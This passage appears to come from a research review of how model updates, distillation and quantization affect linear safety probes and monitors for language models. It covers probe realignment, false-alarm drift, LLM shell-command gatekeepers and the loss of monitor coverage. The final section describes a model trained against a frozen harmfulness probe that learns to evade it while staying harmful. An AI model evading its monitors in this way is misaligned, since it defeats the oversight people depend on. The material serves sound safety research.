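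Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, fitting the maps on separate prompts. In 105 cells the probe didn't need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. This standard is lenient, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 and came back to 0.71 would pass, but the measured recovery was much better than it required. Privacy probes returned to an AUROC of 0.853–0.861, against 0.855 before the updates, and harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958, against 0.951. Duan gives these as the best label-free results, so they may slightly overstate the recovery. Random rotations, and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts, made the probes far worse.

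This is stronger evidence of movement than the refitted probes provide. The map is fitted without labels, so it cannot find a new cue, and the old probe must be detecting the old distinction in its new position. It is less certain that realignment works as well elsewhere. Shire and Kim describe an unpublished submission that tracked frozen probes through the training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, two open-weight models. Realignment closed much of the gap to a refitted probe, but it sometimes levelled off below the refitted probe's performance and sometimes did worse than leaving the old probe unchanged.

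### Probes that survived a turn of 35°

Four months after Duan's study, Tsatsos (2026) reported in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that probes can still work after much heavier training. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1.

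Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest and always tested them on types of prompt left out of training. On the base models, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.010 on the distilled successors, and by between −0.006 and +0.027 on the chat models. On a separate set of 2,474 prompts, none used in training, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

Yet Tsatsos found that training had considerably rotated the safety direction, which runs from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones. Distillation rotated it by 30° to 35° and chat training by 17° to 34°. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUROC.

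A short calculation shows why a turn of that size can do so little. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres $d'$ widths apart. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the activations form two equal round clouds and the safety direction turns away from the probe by an angle $\theta$, the distance between the centres shrinks to $d'\cos\theta$ along the probe's direction, while the width stays the same. An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a $d'$ of 2.09. A turn of 35° multiplies that by 0.82, which gives 1.71 and an AUROC of 0.887. The fall is 0.043, so even this loss wouldn't count as a big drop by Duan's criterion.

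The real probes lost even less separation than the formula predicts. On the distilled models, they kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a probe trained on the successor achieved, compared with a predicted 82% to 86%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the turn was in directions the probe doesn't read, but treats the pattern as exploratory because it rests on four models.

In the realignment example, a 37° turn reversed the ranking. The two prompts differed by 2 along the probe's direction and by 4 perpendicular to it, so the turn mixed a large irrelevant difference into the score. If they had differed only along the probe's direction, at $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, their scores after the turn would have been 2.4 and 0.8, and the ranking would have held. The effect on the ranking depends on how much other variation the turn mixes into the score, which the angle alone doesn't measure.

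Sahoo, Jain and colleagues found the opposite extreme in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. When they perturbed a safety classifier's input embeddings by about 1°, its AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, but its average confidence fell by only 14%. By comparison, distillation turned whole activation vectors by roughly 16° to 38° in a preliminary run by Tsatsos. The 1° drift was simulated, so the result shows how fragile a classifier can be, but not how an actual update affects one.

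Tsatsos claims similar observed accuracy, not equivalence. The intervals for the distilled models include losses of up to 0.045, and they are too narrow because the test rounds share training data. Harmful and harmless prompts were also slightly easier to separate in the distilled models than in the base models, which masks some of the damage to the transferred probes. These probes did worse than probes trained on the distilled models themselves, by 0.006 to 0.033. They also flagged 38% to 68% of benign prompts that sound harmful, compared with 29% to 42% on the base models. Like Duan, Tsatsos didn't measure the models' behaviour, so the result can't link whether a probe still works to a benchmark score.

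### Anchored probes

Bakker and Louizos, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, changed what the probe reads. They choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and describe each activation by its angle to the activation of every anchor:

$$r(x) = \big[\angle(h(x), h(a_1)),\ \ldots,\ \angle(h(x), h(a_k))\big].$$

The probe learns from this list of $k$ angles. Their preferred version, the global one, joins the activations from several layers into one long vector before measuring the angles.

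The experiments used LoRA and QLoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, and tested frozen XSTest probes. On the 7B model, ordinary probes lost an average of 0.048 to 0.081 AUROC, and global anchored probes lost 0.001 to 0.012. On the 3B model, the losses were 0.080 to 0.098 for ordinary probes and 0.033 to 0.042 for anchored ones.

Angles don't change when everything rotates together, but that doesn't explain the result, because Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' old activations in these tests. In the toy case, $(3, 1)$ makes an angle of 18° with an anchor at $(1, 0)$, and the angle is still 18° if the update turns both by 37°. With the anchor left at $(1, 0)$, the turned prompt $(1.8, 2.6)$ makes an angle of 55° with it, so the representation has no protection against rotation. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors on the updated host, the global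 probes did no better overall and sometimes did worse.

Anchoring a single layer didn't reliably help either. On the 7B model, single-layer anchored probes lost up to 0.130, more than the ordinary ones. The advantage may therefore come mostly from reading six layers at once, which reduces the effect of damage to any one layer. This is a conjecture, because the ordinary probes each read only one layer. Running an ordinary probe on all six layers would test it.

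When Bakker and Louizos move a probe between unrelated models, each model computes its own anchor activations, and the rotation argument does apply. Ordinary probes for trivia questions did no better than chance when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two models of the same width and depth, whereas anchored ones transferred well. Anchored probes did not always transfer well, though. One that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787.

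### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between Duan's and Tsatsos's results comes from the choice of task. Both studies used XSTest, Duan for the refusal-compliance probe, and in both, frozen probes mostly kept working on those prompts after fine-tuning. The losses in Duan's headline result came mainly from the privacy and harmfulness probes, and Tsatsos didn't test a privacy probe.

Bakker and Louizos also used XSTest, so the task can't fully explain why their results differ from Duan's. The two studies also had a model family, a host size and six layers in common. Bakker and Louizos's ordinary probes lost 0.048 or more on average, while at most 12% of Duan's fine-tuned XSTest cells fell by 0.05. Neither study isolates the cause, but the training recipes differ, and Duan's main grid has only one safety LoRA adapter per host, whereas Bakker and Louizos averaged over three training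 runs.

The subject of the training may matter more than its amount, but this is a conjecture with some evidence against it. Duan's harmfulness probe degraded mainly under the safety-style updates and lost only 0.017 under the privacy adapter. Probes also survived DeepSeek's distillation, which was far heavier than any of these adapters but taught reasoning, not refusal. However, Tsatsos's probes survived chat training too, and developers normally train chat models to refuse.

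The studies also use different layers of the network. Duan counts all six layers, including ones a developer might never choose, while Tsatsos picks the layer that works best before the update, as do Shire and Kim. Using a layer chosen this way, Shire and Kim found no change in AUROC above 0.0058 in 18 tests on public model updates. But layer choice explains only part of the gap, because the largest loss Tsatsos found at any layer, using a simpler detector, was 0.030.

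The studies also differ in which prompt tokens their probes read. Duan's probes read only the last token, just before a chat model begins its answer. Tsatsos averages the last eight tokens, and Shire and Kim average many more. Training that changes answers could affect that last position more than an average over several tokens. No study has tested this directly, though in a check on 12 cells, Duan found that probes reading the model's response lost more (0.082) than probes reading the prompt (0.030).

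### Blurred features, steady probes

Duan's two studies seem to conflict on 4-bit quantization. In the sparse autoencoder study, only about one in eight of Gemma's features survived rounding to 4 bits, but in the monitor study, quantizing the host models to 4 bits hardly affected the probes. The studies don't conflict at 8 bits, where nearly all the features survived.

Part of the difference lies in the quantizers. The SAE study used plain round-to-nearest, which is cruder than the 4-bit methods in the monitor study. Also, one study used the base version of Gemma-2-2B and the other used the chat version.

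The two measures also differ in strictness. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.95, and rounding adds random noise to its scores until the old and new scores correlate at 0.9. An SAE feature at that level no longer counts as having survived. With bell-shaped scores and equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the separation $d'$ starts at 2.33, and the scores have a total variance of $1 + (2.33/2)^2 \approx 2.35$, in units of the variance within each class. A correlation of 0.9 requires noise with a variance of

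$$\left(\frac{1}{0.9^2} - 1\right) \times 2.35 \approx 0.55.$$

The separation falls to $2.33/\sqrt{1.55} \approx 1.87$, and AUROC falls by 0.043 to about 0.907, which is too small a change to count as a big drop. The same amount of blurring can therefore make a feature "degraded" in one study and leave a probe working well in the other.

Another reason may be what the two detectors measure, though neither study tests this. A probe adds up thousands of entries, so small rounding errors partly cancel, and its training picks out a strong contrast between two sets of prompts. An SAE feature is zero until its input passes a cut-off, so a slight shift can switch a weak feature on or off. This would fit Duan's finding that 6-bit rounding mostly preserved features with high peak activations and mostly lost weak ones. If harmfulness behaves like a strong feature, rounding should have little effect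 on a probe for it.

Probes can also degrade under quantization. On Qwen2.5-3B, Bakker and Louizos measured an average loss of 0.036 from 4-bit quantization alone, most of it in one layer, while on the 7B model the loss was 0.002. To find out how much SAEs and probes differ as detectors, someone would have to run an SAE and a set of probes on the same quantized model, at the same layer, and score both on the same labelled prompts.

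## Threshold experiments: false alarms and misses change while ranking holds

Duan and Tsatsos judged probes mainly by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold in use. A probe can therefore keep the same AUROC on its own benchmark after an update while it overwhelms reviewers with false alarms or misses most harmful prompts.

### Adding 1 to every score

Suppose a probe's scores on benign prompts form a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on harmful prompts form another with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the benign prompts and 75% of the harmful ones.

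If an update adds 1 to every score, any prompt that used to score at least 1.33 reaches the threshold. The probe then flags about 9% of benign prompts and 95% of harmful ones, while AUROC stays at 0.983. If the update subtracts 1 instead, the probe flags 0.04% of benign prompts and 37% of harmful ones, and AUROC is still 0.983.

An update that multiplies every score by 1.5 has a similar effect. The ranking stays the same, but the share of benign prompts flagged rises from 1% to 6%.

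Upward shifts in scores multiply the false-alarm rate most at strict thresholds, because few benign prompts score above them and many score just below. Adding 1 to every score multiplies the rate by about 5 if the threshold was set to flag 5% of benign prompts, by about 9 if it was set to flag 1%, and by about 18 if it was set to flag 0.1%. At the 1% threshold, adding 0.3 is enough to double the rate.

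Varshney ran this test on artificial data with 64 dimensions. After a large shift, AUROC stayed at 0.8037 while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%, not much better than guessing.

### Sixteen public updates

To measure how far real updates move the scores, Shire and Kim tested 16 updates between publicly released models of up to 9 billion parameters. They repeated two on a second dataset, which gave 18 cells. In each cell, they set the threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts on the old host, then counted alarms on the new host with the same probe and threshold.

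With 1,000 benign prompts, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score, so it depends on a handful of prompts and would change with a different sample. Shire and Kim therefore split their benign prompts in 1,000 different ways, each time using one part to set the threshold and the other to test it, and averaged the results.

They classed a probe as failing closed if its false-alarm rate at least doubled, and as failing open if it fell to half or less. Ten of the 18 cells failed closed, one failed open and seven did neither. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and no cell met Duan's criteria for a stale probe. These six cells show the range:

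| Update | Prompts | False alarms, relative to before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 17.4× | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis 2.0 | 6.8× | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | Aegis 2.0 | 3.2× | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055× | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
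| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned stage | WildGuardMix | 5.9× | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training stage | WildGuardMix | 0.9× | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is the average of the ratios from the 1,000 divisions, so it differs from the ratio of the two averages.) At these rates, a service that receives a million benign prompts a day would have about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of about 10,000.

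Detection rose in all ten cells that failed closed, so the harm in those cells is to innocent users and whoever reviews the alarms. The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 lowered detection instead, and its numbers are close to those of the bell curves after subtracting 1. This failure is harder to notice in production because a probe that flags too little doesn't prompt many complaints.

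Comparing the two hosts' activations with the similarity measure CKA didn't reveal the problem either. CKA between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet false alarms more than tripled.

The count of ten is less certain than the largest changes. Shire and Kim chose a ratio of 2 as the cut-off for failure after seeing the first scores, and in four of the ten cells the range of ratios across the 1,000 divisions included 2. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, only five cells failed closed and one failed open, mostly because several ratios that had been just above 2 fell just below it. Because only one cell failed open, the study can't show how common that failure is.

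### Which updates move the threshold

Shire and Kim ran the study in two phases. In the first, eight of nine cells failed, and all eight failed closed. In the second, two cells failed closed and one failed open.

The first-phase updates all started from a base model, and most turned it into a chat model. The second phase mainly covered updates to existing chat models. Shire and Kim warn against taking the difference in results between the phases as evidence that updating a chat model is safer, because the phases differed in other ways too. In the first phase, both hosts read the prompt as raw text. In the second, chat models received it in their usual chat format, and the probes averaged only over the user's message. The phases also used mostly different prompts, and no written rule governed the choice of updates in the first phase.

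Whether a probe fails open or closed can depend on which positions in the prompt it reads. When Shire and Kim used second-phase probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt, none failed closed and three failed open. They also chose the layer again for this test, so the reading position may not fully explain the result.

Some outside evidence suggests that updates to chat models do less damage. Shire and Kim describe *The Base Case*, an anonymous submission still under review, which kept a threshold set for 5% false alarms fixed across the training stages of two models. The ranking held while the false-alarm rate drifted, and updates to an already fine-tuned model changed that rate less than updates to a base model did.

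For the subject of the training, Shire and Kim have a better-controlled comparison. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 with LoRA on either Alpaca, the general instruction dataset, or PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. After 25 training steps, the false-alarm rate was off target by a typical factor of 1.6 across the layers with Alpaca and 10 with the safety data. After 100 steps, the factors were 1.4 and 4.6, so more training didn't mean more damage. (Some of the error with Alpaca is the luck of setting a threshold on 1,000 prompts.)

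These results suggest that safety training moved benign prompts slightly towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. This supports the conjecture from the fine-tuning studies that the subject of the training matters more than the amount, though Shire and Kim trained each adapter only once.

### A model with two numbers

Most of these changes have a simple description, in which the update moves the benign scores up or down and stretches or squeezes them. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the same quantities afterwards. Shire and Kim's two-moment model replaces each old score $x$ with

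$$\tilde{x} = \mu_1 + (x - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

and counts how many of the new values reach the threshold.

Suppose the mean score on benign prompts rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, while the threshold stays at 2.33. A benign prompt that scored 1.6 now scores $0.5 + 1.6 \times 1.2 = 2.42$, so the probe flags it. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. The higher mean alone would have raised it to only 3.4%.

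Before scoring the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the model would come within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in false-alarm rate for at least 80% of the 63 combinations of update and layer. It did so for 90.5%, but most of the rates had hardly changed, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 that changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model succeeded on 17, compared with nine for a version that allowed only the mean to change.

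The model's new mean and standard deviation come from the same prompts whose false-alarm rate it calculates, so it explains the change after the fact rather than predicting it. Still, it shows that a developer can estimate most of the change in the false-alarm rate by running benign prompts through the new host.

### Finding the damage without new labels

Shire and Kim turned this into a test called the estimated-rate check. The developer runs the benign prompts that originally set the threshold $T$ through the updated host, calculates their new mean and standard deviation, and compares the area of the bell curve above $T$ before and after:

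$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example above, $G$ is $0.064/0.010$, or about 6.4.

To test the check, they applied it to 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase, using other benign prompts to determine which probes had actually failed. On average, the probe had failed in about 103 of the 156 combinations. They compared the check with an AUROC rule that warns if a probe meets either of Duan's criteria.

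| Method | Damaged probes flagged | Undamaged probes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored benign prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule flagged only two probes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between two sets of scores, so it also detects changes well below the threshold that cause no extra alarms.

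Counting alarms did about as well as the estimated-rate check. The count depends on the few prompts near the threshold, while the estimate uses all 1,000 scores but relies on their distribution being roughly bell-shaped. The distribution isn't always close enough to that shape. After the Qwen2.5-7B update, about three layers were damaged on average, and the estimated-rate check found only one. I would use the count because it measures what the developer cares about and is easier to explain to an auditor.

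### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-alarm rate has changed, the developer can use the same benign scores to reset the threshold to the lowest value that flags at most 1% of them. This requires only one pass of 1,000 prompts through the new host. In all nine first-phase cells, resetting the threshold brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

Testing a probe on benign prompts doesn't measure how many harmful prompts it misses. After Shire and Kim reset the threshold for the Mistral base-to-instruct update, the probe flagged 35.1% of the harmful prompts in Aegis, down from 39.6% before the update, and 62.6% of those in WildGuardMix, down from 71.3%. The false-alarm rate was back on target in both cases, so checking that rate alone would not have shown that the probe was catching fewer harmful prompts.

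In the bell-curve example, suppose an update adds 1 to the benign scores but leaves the harmful ones unchanged. If the developer raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.33 to bring the false-alarm rate back to 1%, detection falls from 75% to 37%. AUROC also falls, from 0.983 to 0.921, so an AUROC test would expose the loss in this case.

AUROC is less useful for detecting a loss concentrated in a small group of prompts. If 5% of the harmful prompts concern one kind of weapon and their scores drop to the level of benign prompts, AUROC falls by only about 0.024. Re-setting the threshold doesn't help, because the benign scores haven't changed. To find this failure, a developer has to keep labelled harmful prompts of each important kind and count how many the probe flags at the new threshold.

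Varshney's artificial data illustrate the same limit. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the loss when the harmful signal itself had weakened. To distinguish a shift from a weakened signal, Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same prompts. The slope is 1 after a pure shift, and it was 0.69 when the signal was at 60% of its former strength. A low slope alone doesn't prove damage, because shrinking every score by the same factor would also lower the slope without changing the ranking. The points would then still lie on a straight line, whereas Varshney's weakened signal scattered them.

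The benign prompts also have to resemble the ones that the threshold was meant for. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* found that re-setting the threshold on a different population left the false-alarm rate off target. Even when the overall rate stays the same, it can change for particular users. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall rate was only 1.17 times its old value, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe XSTest prompts that sound harmful, a change that people who ask such questions would have noticed.

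### A model that approves shell commands

A threshold can also be implicit in how a language model chooses its answer. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, tested small models as gatekeepers for AI agents. The gatekeeper reads a shell command, an instruction typed to a computer's operating system, and either approves it automatically or refers it to someone else. It approves if it gives the approval label a higher probability than the referral label, so the threshold is the point where the two are equal. Nobody sets that threshold, and quantization can shift the probabilities enough to change the decision.

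They used 301 commands and compared Qwen3 models at 16 bits with versions at about 4 bits. RTN in the table is plain round-to-nearest.

| Model | Version | AUROC | Dangerous commands approved | Safe commands approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 16-bit | 0.895 | 41% | 97% |
| 4B | RTN | 0.834 | 40% | 88% |
| 4B | GPTQ | 0.849 | 31% | 88% |
| 4B | AWQ | 0.830 | 89% | 99% |
| 8B | 16-bit | 0.959 | 46% | 99% |
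| 8B | RTN | 0.960 | 59% | 99% |
| 8B | GPTQ | 0.955 | 70% | 99% |
| 8B | AWQ | 0.952 | 60% | 99% |

The largest change came when AWQ reduced the 4B model's AUROC from 0.895 to 0.830 and raised the share of dangerous commands it approved from about 41% to 89%. A developer checking AUROC would have caught this case, since the fall of 0.065 exceeds Duan's limit of 0.05. But RTN caused almost the same fall without increasing the number of dangerous commands the model approved, so a developer could not have used AUROC alone to tell which of the two versions had become much more permissive.

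The 8B model shows more clearly that a model can fail while its score stays stable. GPTQ changed its AUROC by only 0.004, but the share of dangerous commands it approved rose from 46% to 70%. The published rates imply that 162 of the commands were dangerous, so the quantized model approved about 38 more of them. It still approved 99% of safe commands, so it would have seemed normal in ordinary use.

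Quantization can also have the opposite effect and make a model approve fewer commands. The 1.7B model approved nearly everything at 16 bits, but with AWQ it approved 10% of dangerous commands and 57% of safe ones. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.783 to 0.805.

Hu and Ramachandran reconstructed the quantized models' decisions from the probabilities of the two labels instead of having the models write their answers. For the unquantized models of these sizes, the reconstructed rate of dangerous approvals was within 4 percentage points of the actual rate, so the method can't account for the large changes. However, none of the 16-bit models met the standard for use as a gatekeeper, which was to approve at most 16.7% of dangerous commands and at least 92.1% of safe ones. The experiment therefore shows how far quantization can move a model's decisions, but not that it made a working safeguard fail.

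The threshold also caused part of the initial failure. When Hu and Ramachandran used separate commands to choose a new threshold for the 16-bit 8B model, dangerous approvals fell from 46% to 20%, and the model still approved 96% of safe commands. This large improvement required no retraining, but the model still did not pass.

### How much evidence a threshold needs

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires many benign examples, particularly when the target rate is low. If a threshold is chosen to flag 1% of 1,000 benign prompts, the estimated rate has a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

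*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports a more extreme case. On a test of agents that browse the web, a monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 independent benign examples were available to set its threshold. The monitor raised no false alarms on those examples. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 12%, so it can't support even a 10% target. The paper's procedure did not certify a threshold, despite the absence of false alarms.

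Agents complicate the count further because a monitor may check every step of a task. Suppose it has a 1% false-alarm rate per step and each task has 50 steps. If the false alarms are independent, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. If they all occur in the same few tasks, the share could be as low as 1%. The rate per step is the same in both cases, so a developer has to count whole tasks to find out how many harmless ones the monitor will interrupt.

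## Training the main model changes what its monitor can catch

The tests so far scored monitors on fixed sets of inputs. But many monitors check what the host model does, for example whether its answer is right or its next action is dangerous, so they have to catch the host's errors. Training changes which errors the host makes, so a monitor can become less useful even if it works exactly as before.

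Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Old host | New host |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 tasks | 100 | 40 |
| Host accuracy | 90% | 96% |
| Share of errors the monitor catches | 80% | 25% |
| Errors caught | 80 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 30 |

The host's accuracy rose by six points, but users now see 50% more uncaught errors, 30 instead of 20. If the host makes $E$ errors and the monitor catches a share $C$ of them (its coverage), then $E(1-C)$ errors get through. The new host makes 40 errors, so a developer who assumed that coverage would stay at 80% would expect 40 × 0.2 = 8 uncaught errors. The monitor would have had to catch half of the new host's errors to keep the number of uncaught errors at 20.

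Neither of the usual benchmarks would reveal the problem. The host's score improved, and the monitor still catches 80% of the errors in a stored set from the old host.

Coverage can fall simply because training fixes errors that the monitor was good at catching. If training had removed 60 of the 80 caught errors and changed nothing else, coverage would have dropped to 50%, but the same 20 errors would still have gotten through. For 30 errors to get through, the new host has to make at least ten errors that the old one didn't make and that the monitor misses.

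Scoring the host and monitor together is one way to catch this. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines a monitor's safety gain by comparing the system with and without the monitor, and the residual hazard by comparing the monitored system with a perfect model. If each error counts as one unit of hazard, the safety gain in the example falls from 80 to 10, and the residual hazard rises from 20 to 30.

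### A simulated car and its emergency brake

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used a driving simulator to test whether training a controller changes what its safety monitor can catch. The controller was a neural network trained to drive by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The separate safety monitor used no machine learning. It tracked obstacles with LiDAR, a laser distance sensor, and triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to an obstacle for its speed. They saved the controller at five stages of training, called checkpoints, and left the monitor unchanged.

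Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, with each run ending when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from reaching the situation that caused the crash. Coverage was the fraction of recorded crashes that the monitor prevented.

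Between the first and last checkpoints, in default traffic, the controller's own crash rate fell from 0.95 to 0.29 per kilometre, and the monitor's coverage fell from 76% to 57%. The car with its monitor still became safer overall, with crashes falling from 0.228 to 0.125 per kilometre. But most of that gain had arrived by the second checkpoint, and the later training made the monitored car slightly worse:

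| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, checkpoint 2 → 5 | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice the vehicles, the fifth controller crashed 26% less often than the second when both ran without the monitor, but 18% more often when both ran with it. Averaged over the four traffic levels, using the second controller's coverage to estimate the fifth's crash rate would have given a figure 39% too low.

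The fall in coverage is better supported than the rise in crashes. Each traffic level had 600 runs, and each run could end in at most one crash. With twice the vehicles, the second controller therefore had at most 150 uncaught crashes and the fifth had at most 240, so an 18% difference is less than two standard errors. In default traffic, rounding alone could account for the increase. The increase appears at all four traffic levels, but all five checkpoints come from one course of training.

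Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their car still drove very badly at the last checkpoint. The monitor also could not cause crashes in the replays, whereas a real car that brakes hard for no reason may get hit from behind.

### Language models that check answers

Nobody appears to have repeated the driving experiment. The closest later evidence compares different language models, not stages in one model's training. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge whether the solutions were correct. The judges rejected a substantially smaller share of wrong answers when the solver was a stronger model. Problem difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, since it had no consistent effect on how often the judges rejected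 wrong answers.

When the same judge filtered both models' answers, the accuracy gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%. Any useful filter would narrow the gap somewhat, because the weaker model has more errors to remove. The larger model stayed more accurate, so this pair doesn't reproduce the driving result, in which the better controller gave a worse system. But the study does support the idea that a stronger model's errors are harder to catch.

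A model can be especially poor at catching its own errors. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six models on questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted an average of 71.0% of the wrong ones. Each model then checked the wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53 after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of another model's wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own equally convincing ones.

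Even when the proposed answer was hidden and the models answered the question again from scratch, 79.0% of their new answers matched or were compatible with the original error. A developer who upgrades the host and also uses the new model as its checker can't assume the two will fail independently.

### Testing the pair after every change

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the controller and monitor together whenever the controller changes. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that keep learning, similarly recommends rechecking detection errors, response delays and the ability to recover after any change to the robot's policy, monitor or backup controller. It adds that raising an alarm threshold just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety.

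These tests need errors from the new host, and a better host makes fewer. In the invented example, the host made 40 errors on 1,000 tasks, and the monitor caught ten of them. The 95% confidence interval for the monitor's coverage runs from about 13% to 41%. If the host erred on only one task in 1,000, collecting 40 errors would take about 40,000 tasks.

### Training a model against a probe

Sometimes developers use a monitor's score as a training signal, so the training directly changes what the monitor reads. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports such an experiment with harmfulness probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusals removed. At each step, the model answered harmful and benign prompts, and the probe gave every token of the answer a score $z$. A positive score meant harmful. Training then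 adjusted the model to reduce the average of

$$\max(0,\; 1 + z),$$

which is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. A second term in the objective limited changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests.

The researchers compared frozen probes with two alternatives. In the first, they continued training the same probe on the same labelled examples after each change to the model. In the second, they replaced the probe after each change with a new one trained from scratch.

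With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero, but the model's harmfulness on a separate test stayed above 0.40, where 0 means no harmful help. Training had moved the activations for both harmful and benign answers in the direction that lowers the probe's score, until the harmful ones crossed the boundary. Suppose harmful answers score 2 and benign ones −2, and training subtracts 3 from both. The scores become −1 and −5, so the loss is zero and the probe flags nothing, but the two groups are as far apart as before. An earlier study of harmfulness probes had found the same kind of evasion.

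Updating or retraining the probes allowed the training to reduce harmfulness substantially. The probes rotated by up to about 90° as they followed the model's changing activations. In a similar experiment on honesty with Qwen3-14B, continuously updated probes raised the share of honest answers under pressure from 47% to 63–75%, depending on probe type.

To find out whether harmfulness was still detectable afterwards, the researchers fitted fresh linear probes to the finished models. These are the AUROCs after training against a single linear probe:

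| Probe used in training | Harmful behaviour | Fresh probe, Mistral | Fresh probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | Persisted | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | Fell | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained from scratch | Fell | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Training against groups of 16 non-linear probes gave slightly lower figures, between 0.84 and 0.87. For honesty, the fresh probes reached 0.98 to 0.99 after training, compared with 0.99 before.

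So harmfulness stayed detectable in all three cases, including the one in which the model evaded its probe. An evaluator can't tell from a fresh probe's score whether the model has improved or only learned to evade the old probe. General benchmarks don't help either. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was 0.61 before training, 0.60 after training against a frozen linear probe and 0.62 after training against the updated one. Only testing the model's answers to harmful requests separated the two outcomes.

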